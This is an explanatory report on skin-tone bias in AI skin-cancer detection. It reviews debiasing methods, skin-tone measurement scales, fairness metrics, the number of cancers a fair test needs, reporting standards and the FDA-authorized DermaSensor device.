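A synthetic image can look realistic and still show a form of disease that no patient has. Gottfrois and colleagues give the example of a generated melanoma on very dark skin with bright redness and a pale border, which they say does not occur in real patients. A generator trained on thousands of melanomas on light skin and very few on dark skin is likely to put a light-skin melanoma on a dark background. It could also misrepresent basal cell carcinoma, which is often brown or black in patients of color, by copying the pink nodule shown in textbooks.

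Attia and Mukherjee call this circular because the generator inherits the shortage it is supposed to fix. They also warn that a generator may change a lesion's border or pigment, which help distinguish a melanoma from a mole. An image labeled "melanoma" might then show something a pathologist would call harmless, and no automatic check would detect the error. A network trained on such images could become more confident on dark skin without becoming more accurate. Testing it on images from the same generator would hide the problem, because they would contain the same mistakes.

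Artificial images may still help a network stop relying on skin color, which does not require a perfect picture of the disease. They are much less likely to teach it what an acral melanoma looks like on a dark sole if nobody has photographed enough real cases.

### Repainting the skin around a lesion

Attia and Mukherjee avoided generators for these reasons. Their method, CAMEO, repaints the skin around a real lesion, using maps of what influenced the network. These maps are sometimes unreliable, so the researchers recalculated each one after adding noise too faint to see. The map changed noticeably for about a quarter of 3,000 training images. They kept those images but trained on more repainted versions of them, with a wider range of skin tones.

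Repainting made the network much more consistent. When the researchers placed 150 lesions on six artificial backgrounds, the diagnosis changed with the background in 19.8 percent of cases for the original network and 5.4 percent for the retrained one. Accuracy on the mostly light-skinned HAM10000 test images fell only slightly, from 84.8 to 83.6 percent, which is well within chance, and the AUROC did not change.

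On real photographs of darker skin, however, the gain was only two images in 100. Among the 63 photographs most like the training images, the AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.68. This sample is too small to establish that the method did harm, but the result shows no sign of improvement. A network can give the same wrong answer on every background, so its consistency on repainted pictures is a poor measure of its accuracy on patients.

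Random backgrounds that did not imitate human skin worked as well as the Fitzpatrick tones, with 81.6 against 81.0 percent accuracy on repainted test images. An earlier version that filled the background with one flat color scored only 56.4 percent, probably because the network had learned to use the color as a clue.

### Giving rare skin tones more weight

Reweighting changes how much each image counts in training. A network learns by reducing its loss, a measure of how wrong its answers are, and in ordinary training most of the loss comes from images of light skin. The usual remedy sorts images by skin type and diagnosis and gives more weight to combinations that are rarer than expected if the two were unrelated. If type VI skin makes up 1 percent of a collection and melanoma 10 percent, about 0.1 percent of the images would be expected to show melanoma on type VI skin. If only 0.02 percent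 do, each of them gets a weight of 5.

Paxton and colleagues object that six skin types are too coarse, because tones vary within each type. They gave each image a weight based on how unusual its skin color was:

1. They digitally removed hair and cut out the lesion, leaving only healthy skin.
2. They calculated the individual typology angle for every remaining pixel and recorded how often each angle occurred. The median of these records across the training images served as a reference.
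3. They measured the distance, *d*, between each image's record and the reference. Images with unusual skin colors have larger distances.
4. They estimated how many training images lay near each distance by placing a small bell curve over every image and adding the curves together. The height of the total at *d* is the density, *f(d)*.
5. They turned the density into a weight between 0 and 1:

*w(d)* = 1 − [*f(d)* − *f*min] / [*f*max − *f*min]

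Here *f*min and *f*max are the lowest and highest densities. The loss for one image is then

*L* = −*w(d)* × log(*p*)

where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the correct diagnosis. Suppose *p* is 0.6 for two images, one with a common tone and a weight of 0.05, the other with a rare tone and a weight of 0.95. Without weights each would have a loss of 0.51. With them, the losses are 0.03 and 0.49, so the rare image has 19 times as much influence on training.

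The formula has two weaknesses. It gives an image at the point of highest density a weight of exactly zero, so the network learns nothing from the most typical skin in the collection. It also gives more weight to any unusual color, whether or not the color comes from pigment. Paxton and colleagues found lower accuracy among images with angles above 90 degrees, where the skin looks bluish. That cast is more likely to come from lighting or image processing than from the patient's skin. The researchers acknowledge that the creators of HAM10000, their only dataset, adjusted its brightness and hue.

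In one study, researchers trained three kinds of neural network to sort lesions into seven diagnoses. For comparison, they tried the usual remedy, weighting by skin type and diagnosis, and reported its results for each skin type. The skin types are estimates based on image color.

| Network | Type I, unweighted (1,585 images) | Type I, weighted | Type VI, unweighted (4 images) | Type VI, weighted |
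|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 83.7% | 84.2% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| MobileNetV2 | 84.0% | 84.0% | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Vision Transformer | 84.6% | 83.6% | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

Weighting by type barely changed accuracy on the lightest skin, but the F1 score there fell by about 0.03 in all three networks. On the darkest skin, a change of one or two images could make the method appear to succeed or fail.

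The new method is limited by the same four images. Paxton and colleagues report that it narrowed the accuracy gaps between types for most of the distance measures they tried, but the largest gaps before weighting were between type VI and the rest. In ResNet50, the correlation between accuracy and the number of training images with a similar tone weakened for seven of the 11 measures, but rose from 0.84 to 0.88 for one. The researchers consider the method effective, but they do not report how many cancers the networks caught on dark skin.

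### Training a network to ignore skin tone

Adversarial debiasing is meant to remove skin tone from the information a network uses. In Turning a Blind Eye (TABE), the best-known version in dermatology, a feature extractor turns each image into a list of numbers. One classifier uses those numbers to diagnose the lesion, and another uses them to predict the patient's skin type.

Training uses three losses. The first falls when the diagnosis is right. The second falls when the second classifier guesses the skin type correctly, which trains it to find any trace of skin tone. The third, called the confusion loss, adjusts the feature extractor and falls as the second classifier's guesses become more even. With six skin types, this loss is lowest when the classifier gives each type a probability of one sixth. If the method works, the numbers from the feature extractor still contain the signs of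 cancer but no longer show the skin type.

This approach needs a skin-type label for every training image, and most public images lack one. It can also remove useful information about skin type, which a network may need to classify a lesion correctly if the cancer looks different on dark skin.

In *LesionTABE*, Mexia Diaz, Greenway and Manescu (2026) combined TABE with LesionCLIP, a feature extractor already trained on 438,000 pairs of skin images and descriptions. They trained the combined system on Fitzpatrick 17k to separate malignant from benign lesions, then tested it on PAD-UFES-20, the Brazilian collection. Their fairness score averages two ratios, one for cancers and one for harmless lesions. Each ratio compares the system's performance in its worst skin-type group with its performance in its best, so a score of 1 means equal performance across groups.

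| System | Fairness score, Fitzpatrick 17k | Fairness score, PAD-UFES-20 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Ordinary network with TABE | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| LesionCLIP without debiasing | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| LesionCLIP with TABE (LesionTABE) | 0.82 | 0.56 |

The system's balanced accuracy on PAD-UFES-20 was 71.8 percent, a relative improvement of about 5 percent over the ordinary network. Nearly all the patients in that dataset had lighter skin, so the method probably did not sacrifice accuracy for them. However, the paper does not report accuracy separately for each skin type, and a ratio alone can mislead. A system that catches 90 percent of cancers on light skin and 45 percent on dark skin has a ratio of 0.5. One that catches 60 percent and 48 percent has a ratio of 0.8, but it misses far more cancers on light skin and catches only slightly more on dark skin.

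The small number of dark-skin images is a bigger problem. PAD-UFES-20 contributed 1,090 malignant images, of which five showed type V skin and one showed type VI. If the researchers scored each type separately, misclassifying the one type VI image would reduce the cancer ratio to zero. The LesionTABE score also varied by about 0.11 between repeated runs, nearly as much as the 0.14 improvement.

Debiasing methods also rank differently from one collection to the next. FairDisCo, which likewise tries to separate skin type from disease, had the best score of the ordinary-network systems on Fitzpatrick 17k (0.81) and the worst on PAD-UFES-20 (0.39, below the network with no debiasing). In one comparison, *MIFR* (2026) scored 87 percent on a similar ratio of worst to best accuracy, ahead of PatchAlign at 83 percent and FairDisCo at 67 percent. In a test on different data, PatchAlign scored 89 percent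 and *MIFR* 54. A form of adversarial debiasing that Attia and Mukherjee tried on their repainted test images was 73.4 percent accurate, well below their own method and no better than ordinary training. A good fairness score on one collection is therefore weak evidence that a method will work in a clinic.

### Large pretrained dermatology models

Developers now train large models on hundreds of thousands or millions of skin images before teaching them any particular task. A model that already recognizes borders, textures and colors may need fewer labeled images of cancer on dark skin. The LesionTABE experiment offers some support for this. Without debiasing, LesionCLIP scored slightly higher than the ordinary network on the Brazilian images (0.47 against 0.42), even though it had learned mainly from light skin. It scored lower on Fitzpatrick 17k.

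PanDerm, the model that outperformed physicians in LaGrego's account, has been compared with another model by skin type in at least one paper. *DermINO* (2025), which introduces a rival model of the same name, tested both on a three-category version of Fitzpatrick 17k. The paper reports that DermINO performed consistently on all six skin types. It also reports that PanDerm did relatively well on types III and IV, even though, by its account, PanDerm's training data did not include Asian or darker-skinned patients. This is encouraging, but most Fitzpatrick 17k images show rashes and other conditions that are not growths, so a model could score well without catching many cancers.

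The size of these models also makes them harder to test. The images in Fitzpatrick 17k came from public online atlases, and DDI has been free to download since 2022, so a model trained on a very large set of medical images may already have been trained on the test images. It could then score well on dark skin because it had memorized them. Projects also tend to reuse the same few collections. *Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities* (2025), for example, lists Fitzpatrick 17k, DDI and PAD-UFES-20 among its data sources. A fair test needs images of new biopsied cancers that the developers have never had, and hospitals can collect these only slowly.

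## How should skin tone be recorded and performance compared?

Researchers will learn little from new biopsied cancers on dark skin unless they record each patient's skin tone reliably and compare the results in a way that reveals harmful differences. Both tasks are difficult because most dermatologists record skin type on a scale meant for another purpose, and the common measures of a performance gap can contradict one another.

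### What the Fitzpatrick scale records

A clinician assigns a Fitzpatrick type by asking how the patient's skin reacts to the sun. Type I always burns and doesn't tan, type III tans after an initial burn, and type VI never burns. The type helps a doctor judge how much ultraviolet light a patient can tolerate, but it is only loosely related to skin color. Two people with the same light brown skin may burn differently and so receive different types.

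A Fitzpatrick type describes the whole person, but skin color varies over the body. The soles of someone with type VI skin are usually much lighter than the back, so "type VI" may poorly describe the skin around a suspected acral melanoma.

In image research, labelers often can't question the patient, so they pick the skin type that usually goes with the color they see in a photograph. The label is then a guess about how easily the patient sunburns, based on a color that the camera may have distorted.

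### Swatches, instruments and an angle

The Monk Skin Tone scale has ten shades, which a rater compares with the skin or a picture of it. Sociologists designed it to make images easy to label. The Pantone SkinTone Guide has 138 swatches that differ in lightness and in undertone, from reddish to yellowish. A colorimeter is a handheld instrument that measures skin color while touching the skin, which avoids most of the effects of room lighting. It reports lightness (*L\**, from 0 for black to 100 for white) and the color's position between green and red (*a\**) and between blue and yellow (*b\**).

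The individual typology angle, which several of the studies of ISIC images used, combines two of these numbers:

ITA = arctan[(*L\** − 50) / *b\**] × 180/π

The individual typology angle is calculated from the skin's lightness and yellowness. Skin with a lightness of 70 and a yellowness of 15 has an angle of 53 degrees. At the same yellowness, skin with a lightness of 40 has an angle of −34 degrees. Paxton and colleagues favor the angle because it is continuous, so researchers don't have to decide how many skin tone groups there are.

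The formula ignores redness, and it becomes unstable when the yellowness (*b\**) is close to zero. Raising the lightness from 49 to 51 changes the angle by about 8 degrees if *b\** is 15, but by 90 degrees if *b\** is 1. The usual cut-offs for sorting angles into groups such as "light" and "tan" come from more than 35,000 measurements of people of European ancestry, and researchers added the darker groups later.

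### The 2025 comparison

Weir, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling*, tested these methods on the same patients. They recruited 64 adults at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, with 10 to 12 people of each Fitzpatrick type. A dermatologist assigned the type from each patient's account of how their skin would react to an hour outdoors without sunscreen. In a room with standard lighting, two raters separately matched the skin to Monk and Pantone swatches at 11 set body sites, from the forehead to the sole, and at up to 13 lesions per patient, for a total of 1,329 sites. In 47 patients, the team also took three colorimeter readings at each of the 11 body sites.

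The table shows agreement and overlap. An agreement of 1 means repeated ratings matched perfectly. For the swatches, 0 means the raters agreed no more often than expected by chance, and near misses count as partial agreement. Overlap compares the spread of measured colors within a scale's categories with the distance between categories, so lower is better.

| Method | Steps | Agreement | Overlap of categories |
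|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzpatrick type | 6 | Not measured | 10.59 |
| Monk scale | 10 | 0.75 | 2.70 |
| Pantone guide | 138 | 0.37 (undertone), 0.45 (pigment) | 7.59 |
| Colorimeter | Continuous | 0.98 | Used as the reference |

The colorimeter's 0.98 is not directly comparable with the Monk and Pantone figures, because it measures how consistently one device repeats its own reading, while they measure agreement between two raters. Pantone probably did badly because raters had too many similar swatches to choose from.

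Of the three scales, the Fitzpatrick scale matched measured skin color worst. This was partly because one label had to cover 11 places on the body with different colors, but the scale also did worst at most of those places when the team analyzed them separately. The Monk scale matched best, but not well enough to call it accurate. All three scales scored close to zero on a second measure of overlap, meaning that people in neighboring categories often had the same measured color. Weir and colleagues add that the Monk scale's designers have not published how they chose or spaced its ten shades.

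Weir and colleagues also tested whether the choice of scale affects what an evaluation finds. They ran ADAE, the program that won a 2020 melanoma competition, on 587 lesions that a dermatologist had examined and not found suspicious. ADAE gave higher average cancer scores to lesions on the two darkest Monk shades in the sample, and scores differed more between distant Monk shades than between distant Fitzpatrick types. The team suggests that the Monk scale is therefore better for detecting uneven performance.

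That may be right, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The study measured the difference between two groups as the largest gap between their cumulative score curves, and chance alone makes this gap larger in small groups. Each Fitzpatrick type had 91 to 110 lesions, while the darkest Monk shade had 11. By a rough calculation, chance would produce a gap of about 0.12 between two groups of 100 and about 0.27 between groups of 11 and 123. The higher scores on dark skin would also mean more false alarms, whereas ModelDerm and DeepDerm flagged fewer harmless lesions on dark skin. Because the test included no known cancers, it can't show whether ADAE misses more cancers on dark skin.

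### Why labels from photographs go wrong

Nearly all existing collections lack skin tone labels, so the easiest remedy is to add them based on the images. Weir and colleagues tried three ways of doing this.

At least four weeks later, one of the raters chose Monk shades from three-dimensional photographs of the same patients. Agreement with that rater's own earlier choices was 0.66 for photographs taken with cross-polarized light, which reduces glare, and 0.61 for white light. White light made skin look 0.7 of a shade lighter on average. Agreement was lowest on the sole, at 0.38 and 0.42, which is a particular problem for acral melanoma.

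The researchers also gave dermoscopic images of 618 lesions to users of an app that awards prizes for accurate labeling. The 1,327 users included medical students and undergraduates but only 20 attending physicians. Their majority label matched the dermatologist's Fitzpatrick type for 56 percent of the images. Agreement was highest at the ends of the scale, at 74 percent for type I and 80 percent for type VI, and lowest for type IV, at 36 percent. Some of the mismatches arise because Fitzpatrick type depends partly on how a person's skin burns, which an image can't show. But many studies divide lighter from darker skin at type IV, so photograph-based labels are likely to put many patients in the wrong group.

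Software did worse than people. The team calculated the typology angle from dermoscopic images of healthy skin and compared it with the colorimeter's angle at the same place. Agreement ranged from 0.00 to 0.19, depending on the lighting mode. Because the images contained no lesions, the error must come from sources such as the dermatoscope's light, the camera's color processing and image compression.

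This casts doubt on the estimates of skin tone in ISIC images, because they all relied on the images' colors. Even a ranking from dark to light may be unreliable, since the color shift changed with the lighting mode and public collections mix images from many devices.

A colorimeter reading taken with the photograph avoids most of these problems. It takes a few seconds and little training. However, the instruments cost money, few researchers have tested them in varied clinics, and they cannot measure skin tone from existing photographs. A clinic without one could record a Monk shade in person, note the lighting, and have a second person rate a sample of patients to check agreement.

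### What race records that skin tone does not

Race is a poor substitute for skin color. Ten of Weir and colleagues' 64 patients had type IV skin. Of these, four were White, two were Black, one was Asian, one was American Indian and two gave another race. The 19 Black patients had skin types ranging from IV to VI. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, an October 2026 review, warns against using broad racial or ethnic categories as a biological stand-in for pigment.

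Race can also distort judgments of skin color. Weir and colleagues cite work by Cook and colleagues in which the race of both the rater and the person rated affected Monk and Fitzpatrick ratings, even when skin lightness was the same.

A hospital that recorded only skin color would lose information. Race correlates with insurance, distance from specialists, and how doctors have treated a patient's community, none of which a colorimeter can measure. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) describes an algorithm that used patients' past medical costs to estimate how much care they needed. Although it did not use skin color, it underestimated illness in Black patients because the health system had historically spent less on them.

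US cancer registries record race but not skin tone, so a study linking a tool's errors to cancer stage or survival will need data on race. A good collection would record both, because skin tone is better for testing whether a classifier classifies images correctly, while race is better for finding out who receives worse care.

### Four ways to measure a gap

Once patients are in groups, researchers can compare a tool's performance in at least four ways. In the formulas, P means probability, and the conditions after the vertical bar define which lesions it applies to.

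- **Difference in sensitivity:** P(flagged | cancer, lighter skin) − P(flagged | cancer, darker skin). This compares the shares of cancers caught at the threshold in use.
- **Difference in AUROC:** AUROC on lighter skin − AUROC on darker skin. This doesn't depend on the threshold.
- **Calibration by group:** P(cancer | score = *s*, group) = *s*, for every score and every group. Of all the lesions that score 0.3, for example, 30 percent should be cancers on lighter skin and 30 percent on darker skin.
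- **Disparate-impact ratio:** P(flagged | darker skin) / P(flagged | lighter skin). By convention, a ratio below 0.80 counts as evidence of bias. The 0.80 rule comes from American guidance on hiring, where it compares the shares of applicants from different groups who get the job.

The results can conflict. Suppose two tools each assess 1,000 lesions on lighter skin, 200 of them cancers, and 1,000 on darker skin, 100 of them cancers.

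| Invented tool | Cancers flagged, lighter | Cancers flagged, darker | Harmless flagged, lighter | Harmless flagged, darker | Difference in sensitivity | Disparate-impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 180 of 200 | 90 of 100 | 80 of 800 | 90 of 900 | 0 points | 0.69 (fails) |
| B | 180 of 200 | 50 of 100 | 80 of 800 | 190 of 900 | 40 points | 0.92 (passes) |

Tool A catches 90 percent of cancers in both groups and clears 90 percent of harmless lesions in both. It fails the 0.80 rule only because fewer of the darker-skinned patients have cancer, so it flags a smaller share of them. Tool B misses half the cancers on darker skin but passes because its extra false alarms raise the share of darker-skinned patients it flags.

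Pope and colleagues chose the disparate-impact ratio because it reflects the idea of selecting every group equally, and anyone can calculate it without biopsy results. But selected lesions lead to further tests, which mainly help patients who have cancer and bring everyone else worry and perhaps a scar. The ratio also makes a real difference in how common the disease is look like a fault in the tool. At the melanoma rates in Adamson's slides, a flawless detector used on everyone would have a ratio of about 0.03.

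Good calibration can also hide missed cancers. Suppose a tool that is perfectly calibrated for both groups scores 100 lesions on lighter skin at 0.6 and another 100 at 0.1. On darker skin, it scores 20 lesions at 0.6 and 180 at 0.1. There are then 70 cancers on lighter skin and 30 on darker skin. With a threshold of 0.5, the tool catches 60 of the 70 (86 percent) on lighter skin but only 12 of the 30 (40 percent) on darker skin.

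A developer also can't simply meet every standard at once. Tool A has equal sensitivity and specificity in both groups but unequal positive predictive values, because cancer is more common in the lighter-skinned group. When the tool flags cancer, the chance that it is present is 69 percent on lighter skin and 50 percent on darker skin. Pope and colleagues accept that meeting one criterion therefore doesn't justify calling a model free from bias.

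### Why sensitivity should come first

The best main measure for cancer detection is the difference in sensitivity between skin-tone groups at the threshold clinics will use. The worst error is to classify a cancer as benign, and sensitivity reflects how often that happens among people with cancer. A group's cancer rate doesn't affect sensitivity, except through what the classifier has learned about that rate.

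Sensitivity should be published alongside specificity for each group. A developer could close a sensitivity gap by flagging nearly every lesion on dark skin, or by catching fewer cancers on light skin, and publishing both measures would reveal either tactic. AUROC helps explain a gap. If it is equal across groups, a different threshold may be enough, but if it is lower on dark skin, the classifier needs better training. Calibration matters most when a doctor sees the score and reads it as a probability.

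The main objection to sensitivity is that it depends on which cancers are in the test. Two thirds of the dark-skin cancers in the Stanford collection were rare types, and the melanomas on darker skin in the VisualDx study were more advanced. Such differences can create a gap unrelated to skin color or hide one that is related to it, so a comparison should match cancers by type and stage or report them separately. That requires more cancers, which are already the scarcest cases in a test.

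### How many cancers a test needs

If a tool catches 9 of 10 cancers on darker skin, its sensitivity in the test is 90 percent, but its true sensitivity could be much lower. A standard formula for the 95 percent interval, known as the Wilson interval, is

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p* is the observed share, *n* is the number of cancers and *z* is 1.96. For 9 of 10, it runs from about 60 to 98 percent. The test is compatible with a tool that misses two cancers in five and with one that misses almost none.

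| Cancers in the test | Cancers caught | 95% interval for sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 60–98% |
| 50 | 45 | 79–96% |
| 100 | 90 | 83–94% |
| 250 | 225 | 86–93% |

The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on the number of cancers tested, not the total number of images. Shah and Agarwal tested four applications on 102 photographs, but their reported percentages imply only 17 cancers in each skin-type group. An application that caught 7 of the 17 would have a 95 percent confidence interval for sensitivity of 22 to 64 percent.

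Comparing two groups takes more, because both estimates are uncertain. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of cancers required in each group is roughly

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true sensitivities. With 85 and 75 percent, this is 7.84 × (0.1275 + 0.1875) / 0.01, or about 250.

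| True sensitivity, lighter skin | True sensitivity, darker skin | Cancers needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | about 60 |
| 90% | 80% | about 200 |
| 85% | 75% | about 250 |
| 70% | 60% | about 350 |
| 90% | 85% | about 680 |

By the same formula, the Stanford collection is large enough to reliably detect only gaps of about 25 points or more between its lightest and darkest groups. For melanoma alone, the target of 250 cases is about 70 percent of the melanomas that doctors diagnose in Black Americans in a year.

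Researchers need fewer cancers on darker skin if they include more on lighter skin. With ten cancers on lighter skin for each one on darker skin, the 85-versus-75 comparison would need about 160 on darker skin instead of 250. However many cancers on lighter skin they add, they would still need at least about 150 on darker skin.

Finding no significant difference between groups does not show that a tool is fair. If a tool's true sensitivity is 85 percent in both groups, researchers would need about 200 cancers in each to show that any gap is smaller than ten percentage points. Several of the studies that reported no significant gap had fewer than 50 cancers on darker skin.

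These numbers make the finer scales harder to use for comparison. Comparing all ten Monk shades with 250 cancers in each would take 2,500 cancers. Even Weir and colleagues, who recruited equal numbers of every Fitzpatrick type, had no lesion on the darkest Monk shade. A sensible compromise is to record tone as finely as possible, then compare two or three broad groups. Researchers should choose those groups before they see the results, or they could draw the boundary wherever the gap looks smallest. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* recommends choosing groups in advance and reporting an interval around every estimate. With enough data, researchers could instead fit a curve of sensitivity against measured color, which would use every case without drawing boundaries.

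### Standards for reporting and testing

The best-known standard for this field is CLEAR Derm, a 25-item checklist that 19 members of ISIC's working group on artificial intelligence agreed on in 2021 (Daneshjou, Barata and colleagues, *Checklist for Evaluation of Image-Based Artificial Intelligence Reports in Dermatology*). Developers should report where patients came from, their sex, their race or ethnicity, and their skin tone. They should also explain how they assessed skin tone, including the scale and whether the rater saw the patient or only a photograph. Other items cover biopsy-based labels for cancers, a test on images from an outside source, and an assessment of bias. The working group also wants accuracy broken down by demographic group "if possible."

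Reviewers mark each item on a reporting checklist as present or absent, so a developer with no skin tone data can comply by explaining the drawbacks of not having any. The checklist also sets no minimum number of cancers for each group. It helps readers recognize a weak test, but a tool can satisfy every item and still have a large performance gap between groups.

The STANDING Together recommendations cover health data of every kind. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed, and Alderman and colleagues describe three rounds of online voting and a two-day meeting that produced 29 recommendations. According to HTN's *Research study involving 350 experts from 58 countries offers recommendations* (2025), 18 of them concern how dataset creators should document their data, for example with a plain-language summary. The other 11 are for people who use the data to build or test a tool.

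Those users should identify "contextualised groups of interest," groups with known or suspected worse outcomes in the tool's intended use, and check its performance in each. For skin cancer, that could mean Black patients with lesions on the soles, a combination that separate figures for race and body site would not show. Alderman and colleagues warn that merging small groups into "other" or "mixed" can hide them. Google's SCIN collection deliberately merges small groups to protect privacy, which conflicts with this advice. The recommendations are meant to prompt inquiry rather than serve as a checklist, which makes them adaptable but makes compliance hard to verify.

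Google researchers proposed a more demanding standard than equal accuracy in their HEAL framework, published in 2024. It estimates how likely a tool is to perform better for groups whose health is worse. For melanoma, which group that is depends on the measure. Black patients have the lowest five-year survival, so a tool should be most accurate for them if survival is the measure. But White people have the most deaths per 100,000 people, and a tool that works best on light skin could pass if that rate is used instead.

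### The Johns Hopkins and FDA audit tool

These standards leave it to people to notice what is wrong with a dataset. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the Food and Drug Administration built a tool, G-AUDIT, that searches for some problems automatically. ICT&Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) reported its publication in July. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, explain how it works. For each recorded attribute, such as age, sex or image size, it calculates two numbers:

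1. *Utility* is how much knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the diagnosis. If *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the diagnosis and *H*(*Y*|*A*) is what remains once the attribute is known, the utility is *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y*|*A*), adjusted for chance.
2. *Detectability* is how well a neural network can work out the attribute from the image alone.

An attribute that scores high on both is a possible shortcut, because a classifier could learn to use it in place of signs of disease. Someone with medical knowledge must then decide whether the link is a flaw in the data or a real feature of the disease.

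On the 25,331 images of the ISIC 2019 collection, the tool flagged each image's year, height and width, with utilities of about 0.05 and detectabilities of about 0.87. Image size has nothing to do with cancer, but it can reveal which camera or clinic produced the picture. To estimate how much such a shortcut might hurt performance, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial mark to images, varying how closely it matched the diagnosis. They trained classifiers on these images and tested them on images where the mark indicated the wrong diagnosis. When the mark's utility was about 0.05, the AUROC fell by roughly 0.2.

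Fitzpatrick skin type had a utility of 0.000 and a detectability of 0.424, so a network could partly recognize skin type, but skin type gave no information about the diagnosis. This doesn't show that the dataset is free of skin-tone problems. The team excluded images with missing information, and Pope and colleagues found no images labeled type V or VI in the ISIC archive in 2024, so the result probably describes light and medium skin. A collection in which every patient had type II skin would also have a utility of zero, because an attribute that never varies can't predict anything. The tool looks for misleading patterns in the existing data, so it can't detect a shortage of dark skin.

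Utility is also an average over all the images, so a small group barely affects it. Cancer rates in Pope and colleagues' test images differ nearly twofold between lighter and darker skin, but by a rough calculation this gives a utility of only about 0.01. Such an audit usefully supplements a test of sensitivity by skin tone but cannot replace one.

### Whether developers follow the standards

There is little evidence on whether studies follow the CLEAR Derm checklist. Choy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic review of deep learning image analyses for the diagnosis and monitoring*, examined 64 studies of skin conditions other than growths and found that 12 (19 percent) reported ethnicity or skin type. Ten gave Fitzpatrick types, but only four of those said how many participants had each type, and in those four more than 85 percent had types II to IV. The search ended in June 2022, six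 months after CLEAR Derm appeared, so these figures are better treated as a baseline than as a measure of the checklist's effect. They are similar to those in the earlier review, where 14 of 70 studies reported race or ethnicity.

Some reviewers now use CLEAR Derm to grade studies. *Use of AI in Identification of Sexually Transmitted Infections and Anogenital Dermatoses*, a 2025 review, scored studies on all 25 items. General standards have also multiplied, and a developer could reasonably be unsure which to follow. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Radiology*, a 2026 review, lists separate documents for diagnostic accuracy studies, prediction models, early clinical use and clinical trials, several of which were unfinished when the ISIC group wrote CLEAR Derm.

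None of these documents is written for the person using the phone or dermatoscope. The Australian-led consensus statement *Minimum labelling requirements for dermatology artificial intelligence-based Software as Medical Device (SaMD)* (Ingvar, Oloruntoba and colleagues, 2024) noted that there were no clear minimum requirements for what the label of such a product should tell its users. The FDA's *Identifying and Measuring Artificial Intelligence (AI) Bias for Enhancing Health Equity* describes the lack of methods for measuring bias and performance in subgroups as a major gap in regulatory science. In October 2026, nearly five years after CLEAR Derm, *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* reported that dermoscopy studies of skin of color still rarely give sensitivity or specificity separately for each skin type.

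## What do regulators and health services require of tools already in use?

Doctors in the United States and England already use automated tools on patients with darker skin, although tests of those tools included few cancers on such skin. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) responded by requiring a caution on the label and more testing after the product went on sale. England's health service asks a clinician to check the software's results.

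### DermaSensor

On January 12, 2024, the FDA authorized DermaSensor, a handheld device that helps primary care doctors decide whether to refer a patient to a dermatologist. Doctors may use it only on patients aged 40 or over, and only on lesions they already find suspicious.

DermaSensor analyzes reflected light instead of a photograph. The doctor touches the lesion with a fiber-optic tip, which sends in a pulse of white light from a xenon lamp. A second fiber collects the reflected light, and a spectrometer measures its strength at 47 wavelengths. According to DermaSensor (2026), the pattern depends on features that a pathologist would look for under a microscope, such as the size of the cell nuclei and the density of melanocytes. A classifier compares the pattern with those of known cancers and harmless lesions, then displays either "Monitor" or "Investigate Further" with a score from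 1 to 10.

Because the tip rests on the lesion itself, room lighting, camera settings and the surrounding skin affect this method much less than they affect photographs. But melanin absorbs light, so pigment still affects the measurement, and the classifier still depends on its training examples. Irving Bigio, who developed the technique and advises the company, says in Boston University's *Innocent Mole or Skin Cancer?* that it works equally well on different skin tones, but the development data could not have established that. Innolitics' *DEN230008* (2024), a copy of the FDA's decision summary, gives the skin types of the patients whose lesions the company used to train and then tune the classifier.

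| Fitzpatrick skin type | Training patients | Tuning patients |
|---|---|---|
| I–III | 643 | 315 |
| IV | 46 | 50 |
| V | 8 | 54 |
| VI | 3 | 16 |
| Unknown | 367 | 3 |

Only 11 of the 700 training patients with a known skin type had Fitzpatrick type V or VI skin. The tuning group had 70, a much larger share, but it included only 15 Black patients. At most 36 of the 438 tuning patients identified as anything other than White, so at least 34 of the 70 with type V or VI skin must have identified as White. Some may have been Hispanic people with dark skin. Others may have had lighter skin that rarely burns, since the Fitzpatrick scale classifies skin by how it reacts to the sun.

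The main clinical study took place at 22 primary care sites, 18 in the United States and four in Australia. Doctors biopsied 1,579 lesions from 1,005 patients, and 224 were cancers. DermaSensor reports that the device flagged 95.5 percent of the cancers, while the doctors caught 83.0 percent. The device's specificity was only 20.7 percent. By a rough calculation, it flagged 214 cancers and about 1,075 harmless lesions. It gave a "Monitor" result for 280 harmless lesions and ten cancers, so that result was wrong about once in 29 times.

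Sensitivity was 96 percent among the 729 patients with skin types I to III and 92 percent among the 276 with types IV to VI. CancerNetwork (2024) reports 48 skin cancers, apparently in the darker-skinned group, which fits because 44 of 48 is 92 percent. That would leave 170 of 176 cancers caught in the lighter-skinned group, or 97 percent, one point above the reported figure. With 48 cancers, the 95 percent interval for sensitivity on darker skin runs from about 80 to 97 percent. The result is encouraging and rules out a drop as large as DeepDerm's on the Stanford photographs, but the gap between the two groups could still be ten points or more.

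Grouping skin types IV to VI could also hide lower sensitivity on the darkest skin. In the Stanford test, the loss of sensitivity was concentrated in types V and VI, and a combined figure can look good if most of the cancers were on type IV skin. A figure for all cancers also doesn't show how the device performs on melanoma. The FDA acknowledged having less data on melanoma in patients with types IV to VI, and it advises doctors to base referrals of suspicious pigmented lesions in this group mainly on their own clinical concern.

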